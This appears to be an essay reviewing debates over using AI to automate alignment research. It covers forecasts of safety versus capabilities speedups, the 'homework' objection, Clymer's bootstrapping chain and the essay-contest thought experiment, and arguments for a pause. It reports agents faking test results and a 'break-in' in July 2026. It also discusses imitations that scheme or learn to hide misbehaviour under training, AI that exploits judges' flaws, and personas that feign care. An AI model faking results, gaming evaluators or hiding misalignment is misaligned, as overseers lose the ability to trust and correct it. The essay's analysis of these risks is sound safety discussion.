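| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

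The biggest advantage of capabilities research is clear feedback, but its need for computing power nearly cancels that advantage. If progress depends on huge training runs, extra researchers can't add much. Most of its remaining lead comes from engineering, sabotage and money. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the lead to 0.14, and a slightly higher weight would reverse it.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and is unsure of the weights, so the overall ranking could easily change. Individual areas also scored very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Building the software that lets models act as agents scored 7.35, while alignment theory scored 4.04. Improving the algorithms for a model's initial training scored 5.37, below three of the five safety areas.

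Lermen reaches the same conclusion as Wehner by arguing that ability is easier to test than intentions. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable score for honesty or for not seeking power. Lermen also argues that a model can fake good behaviour but not high performance. That contrast looks too sharp, since July's agents were trying to fake results on a test of ability. But customers soon notice when a model can't do the job, while a model with hidden bad aims may do it very well.

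If capabilities research does speed up first, the few months that Cirstea's plan requires become much harder to secure. Lermen combines two trends, a doubling of AI computing power every seven months and a halving every eight months of the computation needed for a given level of performance. Together they double effective computing power every T months, where

1/T = 1/7 + 1/8, so T ≈ 3.7.

At that rate, effective computing power grows by about 45% in two months. If AI made research on algorithms ten times faster and the supply of chips grew as before, two months would bring 20 months of progress on algorithms, and effective computing power would grow about sevenfold. The automated researchers would be trying to align AI systems that were changing rapidly. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware or a shortage of good new ideas could prevent this acceleration.

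### Cirstea's disagreement, and what companies keep private

In another undated comment, Cirstea takes the opposite view with a "strong disagree". Cirstea knows of no published result in automated capabilities research as strong as Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, or as a paper in which AI agents discovered new state-of-the-art methods of attacking language models. Cirstea's explanation is that much prosaic safety research needs far less computing power than capabilities research, so automated researchers can make many more attempts for the same money.

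The explanation is sound, but it applies best to problems with a quick and trustworthy score, and much less to fuzzy tasks. In Wehner's forecast, the same consideration nearly cancels the advantage that capabilities research gets from clear feedback.

Published results are a poor way to compare safety and capabilities research, however much of the literature Cirstea reads. Companies have reasons to share safety methods but keep better training methods from their rivals. If they published 80% of their safety results but only 10% of their capabilities results, equal numbers of publications would mean they had eight times as many capabilities results as safety results. The true proportions are unknown, but OpenAI says it weighs openness about its research against protecting proprietary information. Cirstea has quoted a talk in which a speaker said GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another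 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on text into a useful assistant, so this looks like a substantial capabilities result.

OpenAI's measurements give a partial view of the private work. A second instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

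That failure rate counts against the simplest version of the capabilities-first argument. Engineers can measure fairly easily whether such code works and how fast it runs, and Wehner ranked training and inference efficiency second among the ten areas for automation. Clear feedback evidently isn't enough to ensure success, but success rates also depend on how hard the tasks are, and people may give agents harder problems where they already rely on them most.

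None of these figures separates alignment from capabilities, so they can't show which is ahead, but they do show that automation is already speeding up work inside a company whose main business is making more capable models. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is well short of Cirstea's fully automated researcher, but partial automation can still help a company build stronger models sooner.

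OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that safety will keep up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. These statements are stronger evidence on this question than a count of published papers, because they come from people who can see the private results.

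Wehner's advice is nevertheless close to Cirstea's. Wehner wants safety researchers to start building tools now to automate their work, and to turn more of their problems into ones with a clear score. Wehner also suggests that companies could use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. A company that agreed would have to decide how to use the rest of its computing power during that month. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power used for its reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

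## Does the plan get the problem backwards?

OpenAI's agents misbehaved in July 2026 while people were still overseeing them. Cirstea's plan eventually hands most of that oversight to AI as well, and some critics object that this assumes what the plan is supposed to deliver. To have good grounds for acting on an AI's conclusions about alignment, a laboratory must either check the work or know that the AI is honest and competent enough to believe. But people want the AI's help because they can't tell which solutions would work, and an AI they could safely believe on that question would already be aligned. Either way, the laboratory would already need most of what it hoped to get from the plan.

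Yudkowsky turned this into a slogan in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which TIME published about three months before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. He wrote that OpenAI intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework". A student who gets someone else to do the homework can't tell whether the answers are right. A teacher can mark schoolwork because the teacher has the answers, but nobody has the answers for superintelligence, and the first full test comes when somebody builds one.

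Cirstea argues that the first AI would be easier to trust than the last, because it only has to be about as clever as the people supervising it. The objection would be decisive if both were equally hard to trust. Carlsmith likewise aims for an AI that safely does research at the level of top human experts. Some help requires even less trust. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a procedure that people designed, such as a routine safety test, from automating research, including its ideas. People can use AI to run a test without relying on its judgment about alignment, but Cirstea's plan also depends on automating the ideas.

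### The essay contest

Josh Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, defends a plan much like Cirstea's in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). By "passing the buck" he means reaching the point where AI agents do most of a company's AI software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. He imagines agents finishing 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, or 5,000 working days of output, which would make human approval a formality. Clymer thinks human researchers should mainly prepare for this handover and leave most of the work on superintelligence to the AI.

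Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which Open Philanthropy, in 2020, believes AGI will arrive in 2050 and wants an AI that would honestly tell it if this belief was groundless and driven by social conformity. It can train the AI only on its own material. Whenever it holds an essay contest about what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to somebody who reassures them that AI is even less of a risk than they thought. Yudkowsky asked how Open Philanthropy could use these verdicts to get an AI with better views than the judges have.

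Ordinary training would teach the AI to write what the judges like, and more verdicts would teach it their taste more precisely. If the judges made random mistakes, many would cancel out, which is one reason a weak teacher can sometimes train a model that outperforms it. But these judges all err in the same direction. Yudkowsky says his own institute, MIRI, would have the same problem. People can train an AI to find a solution if they can recognise one, but otherwise they will train it to exploit the flaws in their judgement.

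One commenter called the example unfair because Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra had given a 15% chance of AGI before 2036, but the puzzle doesn't depend on the history.

### Clymer's answer

Clymer first suggested a chain of small steps. Developers would build an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher (his example is Yudkowsky) working for three months. Copies of it would build and check an AI that imitates six months of work, which would build one that imitates twelve months, and so on up to decades. Each AI would differ little from its predecessor, so the main danger at each step would be a successor that only pretended to be aligned.

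Small risks can still add up. Getting from three months to a thousand years takes about twelve doublings. If each doubling had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, all twelve would preserve it only 54% of the time. At 99%, they would do so 89% of the time. Clymer answered that faithful imitations would watch for such drift and repair one another, which should improve the odds as long as the early ones really are faithful.

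Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to imitate him would already be dangerous. Another commenter asked what developers should do if they caught an early imitation scheming. Training against the warning sign might remove the scheming or teach the AI to hide it, and developers mostly wouldn't know which. Clymer suggested using one detection tool to test whether training against another had worked. The commenter agreed that some progress of this kind is possible, but only with "constant paranoia" about fooling oneself.

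The chain also assumes that many short-lived workers can do what one long-lived worker can. A commenter doubted this, partly because the research organisation Ought had tried roughly that experiment without success. Clymer conceded that the chain was probably a very poor design, and said he had meant it to illustrate how trust could pass from one AI to the next. He expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then finish with tasks that people have to judge.

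This leads back to the essay contest. Why should an AI that does well on checkable tasks also give honest and correct advice about whether its successor is safe, when nobody can check that advice?

Clymer gives a fuller answer in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), which attributes the objection to both Yudkowsky and Wentworth. He proposes training AI to seek the truth. Open Philanthropy's judges would grade how agents change their minds in response to evidence, instead of grading essays on AI risk. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Several agents with slightly different training would then debate the question that matters and give a joint answer. To test the method, developers could withhold all data from after 2020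 and see whether the agents predict later events or rediscover later results.

The test avoids the judges' bias because forecasts are checked against events. If an AI had forecast progress in AI much better than the judges had, they would have a reason to listen to it. The test is weaker for alignment theory, where what counts as a "key result" depends partly on what experts later came to accept. One commenter added that an AI trained to look open-minded may learn only to appear that way. Another pointed out that the AI might recognise whether it was doing original research or work that people knew how to grade. Developers could prevent this only by withholding so much knowledge that the AI might be of little use.

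Clymer accepts that truth-seeking fails if the agents are "egregiously misaligned", for instance because they fake honesty or care only about approval. If they are roughly as earnest as human researchers and stay that way, he expects them to do about as well as people with far more time would. But earnestness doesn't guarantee competence. A commenter on his first post imagined a kind musician put in charge of a country's economy, who might ruin it despite being sincerely kind.

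So Clymer no longer needs people to judge every answer, but before they hand over the work, they must know that the first AI researchers are honest and that their good habits will carry over to questions nobody can check. Both are hard to establish, but doing so is still a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence, so the plan isn't strictly circular.

### Cirstea's evidence from current AI

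The homework slogan gives no reason to think a human-level researcher will be hard to trust, and Cirstea sees some reason to think it won't be. In an undated comment, Cirstea calls current AIs "surprisingly safe and aligned" and thinks Anthropic's Claude models are probably already more prosocial companions than the median human.

Cirstea's case for a tenfold speedup likewise depends on the claim that models pose little existential risk even though they are skilled at programming and mathematics. If this continues, AI may become good enough to do alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, which would give developers the trustworthy first researcher that the critics say they lack.

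A forum exchange, *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*, contains a more careful version of this argument. One participant thinks models' skill at programming and mathematics is growing faster than their misbehavior or their ability to commit covert sabotage. Both trends would therefore have to change abruptly for AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the speed of research. The participant admits that the tests for misalignment aren't good, and would reconsider if misalignment grew worse while models stopped improving at choosing research ideas. Another participant objects that the harmlessness of current models is weak evidence about a model able to double the speed of research on aligning superintelligence.

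Later evidence is mixed. The July break-in was worse than earlier known cases of cheating, but OpenAI's next model did far better on a related test. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Even if models go on behaving this well, a constant rate of misalignment could cause more harm as AI becomes more capable and companies let it do more. Cirstea's evidence also covers only misalignment that people have noticed. And it doesn't address the essay contest example, in which the AI misleads the judges by learning what they reward, without any wish to betray anyone.

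### Who aligns the successors?

Cirstea answered a related worry in the comments on Bostock's *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Bostock starts from the theory that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and that later training selects one persona, a human-like character such as Anthropic's Claude. This would explain why a model trained on archaic bird names can start answering questions in Victorian prose, since it would have taken on a character from that period. Bostock agrees that choosing a helpful persona seems to work well for current AI.

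But no text in the training data comes from a superintelligence. Bostock expects a company to turn Claude into one through huge amounts of reinforcement learning, and the model would then have to extrapolate what its character would do in situations no human has faced. Bostock asks what today's Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", nonsense words standing for choices that we can't yet describe. People's values would also develop if they became far wiser, but by a different process. Bostock sees no reason to expect the two processes to end in the same place, and thinks they probably won't.

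Cirstea replied that developers don't need to align a superintelligence directly. They can instead build human-level automated safety researchers, whose personas "should (quite easily) be (represented) in the training data", and leave most of the remaining problem to them.

This avoids the problem of the missing example for the first generation, because human safety researchers have written plenty for a model to imitate. It doesn't entirely resolve Bostock's worry about training, since heavy reinforcement learning could distort the persona long before superintelligence. The training data also has no examples of a safety researcher working as 100,000 simultaneous copies.

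Bostock's problem returns when these researchers have to align a successor smarter than any human. They will have no example of a good superintelligence to copy, and the people they imitate haven't solved the problem either. A commenter compared this to a proof by induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Cirstea's reply offers a first case, but nobody knows how to make an agent smarter without losing some of what made it safe. The commenter added that attempts to enhance human intelligence might fail for the same reason, so the difficulty isn't specific to language models.

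There are some reasons for hope. One commenter predicts that a model's motivations will mostly persist as it improves, which would let developers shape them early. But a persona that only pretended to care about people might turn on them once it had power. Another commenter thinks each generation of models needs only to judge proposals well enough for the next to help even more. The automated researchers in Cirstea's plan might also use their numbers and speed to find a method that doesn't rely on personas. Cirstea's reply doesn't explain how they would, and by then people would have few ways to check their work.

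The researchers might instead conclude that they can't align a successor. One commenter hoped that an AI that cared about alignment would then decide to stop. Another replied that a company would retrain a model that refused to work. A third expected companies to keep building models that give accurate answers, and thought such a model would advise against continuing unless its makers had "a lot of risk tolerance".

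### Should people stop instead?

Yudkowsky reached that conclusion in the TIME essay, which calls on the world to "shut it all down". Michael Dickens also wants a global halt, lasting until someone can prove superintelligence safe. In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025), he argues that we can see bootstrapping is a bad plan without knowing exactly how it would fail. In his view, companies that intend to have AI solve alignment are admitting they don't expect to solve it themselves. He says they face a problem of unknown difficulty, rely on a technique nobody has ever used, and could kill everyone if they fail.

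Dickens compares them to a space agency that wants to land on the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. Its wooden rockets burn up, but it takes comfort in having moved from maple to oak. The comparison is a good warning against treating each better-behaved model as proof that superintelligence is within reach. It is less fair to the research itself, which a laboratory could pursue without committing to build a superintelligence. A global halt would also be new, but if it broke down, the race would resume and people could try again, which they could not do if a misaligned superintelligence had killed everyone.

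Dickens considers the reply that a careful company must go ahead because a worse one will otherwise get there first. He thinks this is mistaken but understandable, and complains that companies' plans don't admit how dangerous they are or say that a halt would be better. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment?*, he also doubts that companies will spend enough on bootstrapping when the time comes. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team supports this doubt.

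Cirstea doubts that a halt is achievable, and in an undated comment called a pause "obviously" not politically tractable at the time. Cirstea has cited five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The typical American respondent put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be society's very highest priority. Cirstea expects public concern to take a long time to become policy, and much of that policy to be ineffective or misguided.

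Even if a pause were possible, Cirstea would want it later, after AI had automated safety research or at least made safety work on current kinds of AI about ten times faster. There are few human safety researchers, so an early pause would allow relatively little research. If AI made them ten times as productive, a one-year pause would allow as much research as a ten-year pause without AI. Judged only by the amount of research, waiting is better as long as the chance of securing an equally long pause later is more than a tenth of the chance now.

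But waiting also means living with more capable AI, and companies may find it harder to stop. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* takes large speedups seriously but still opposes pushing capabilities until AI is extremely useful for alignment and then stopping. Its author warns that the more momentum something has, the longer it takes to stop. Somebody would also have to decide when safety research had become ten times faster, and counting experiments wouldn't settle that if many of the results were slop.

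The politics have changed since Dickens wrote. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but didn't call for a pause. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development in September. Cirstea's pessimism about coordination therefore looks less obviously right, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) name competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Companies could slow down on their own at any time, but their proposals depend on rivals doing the same.
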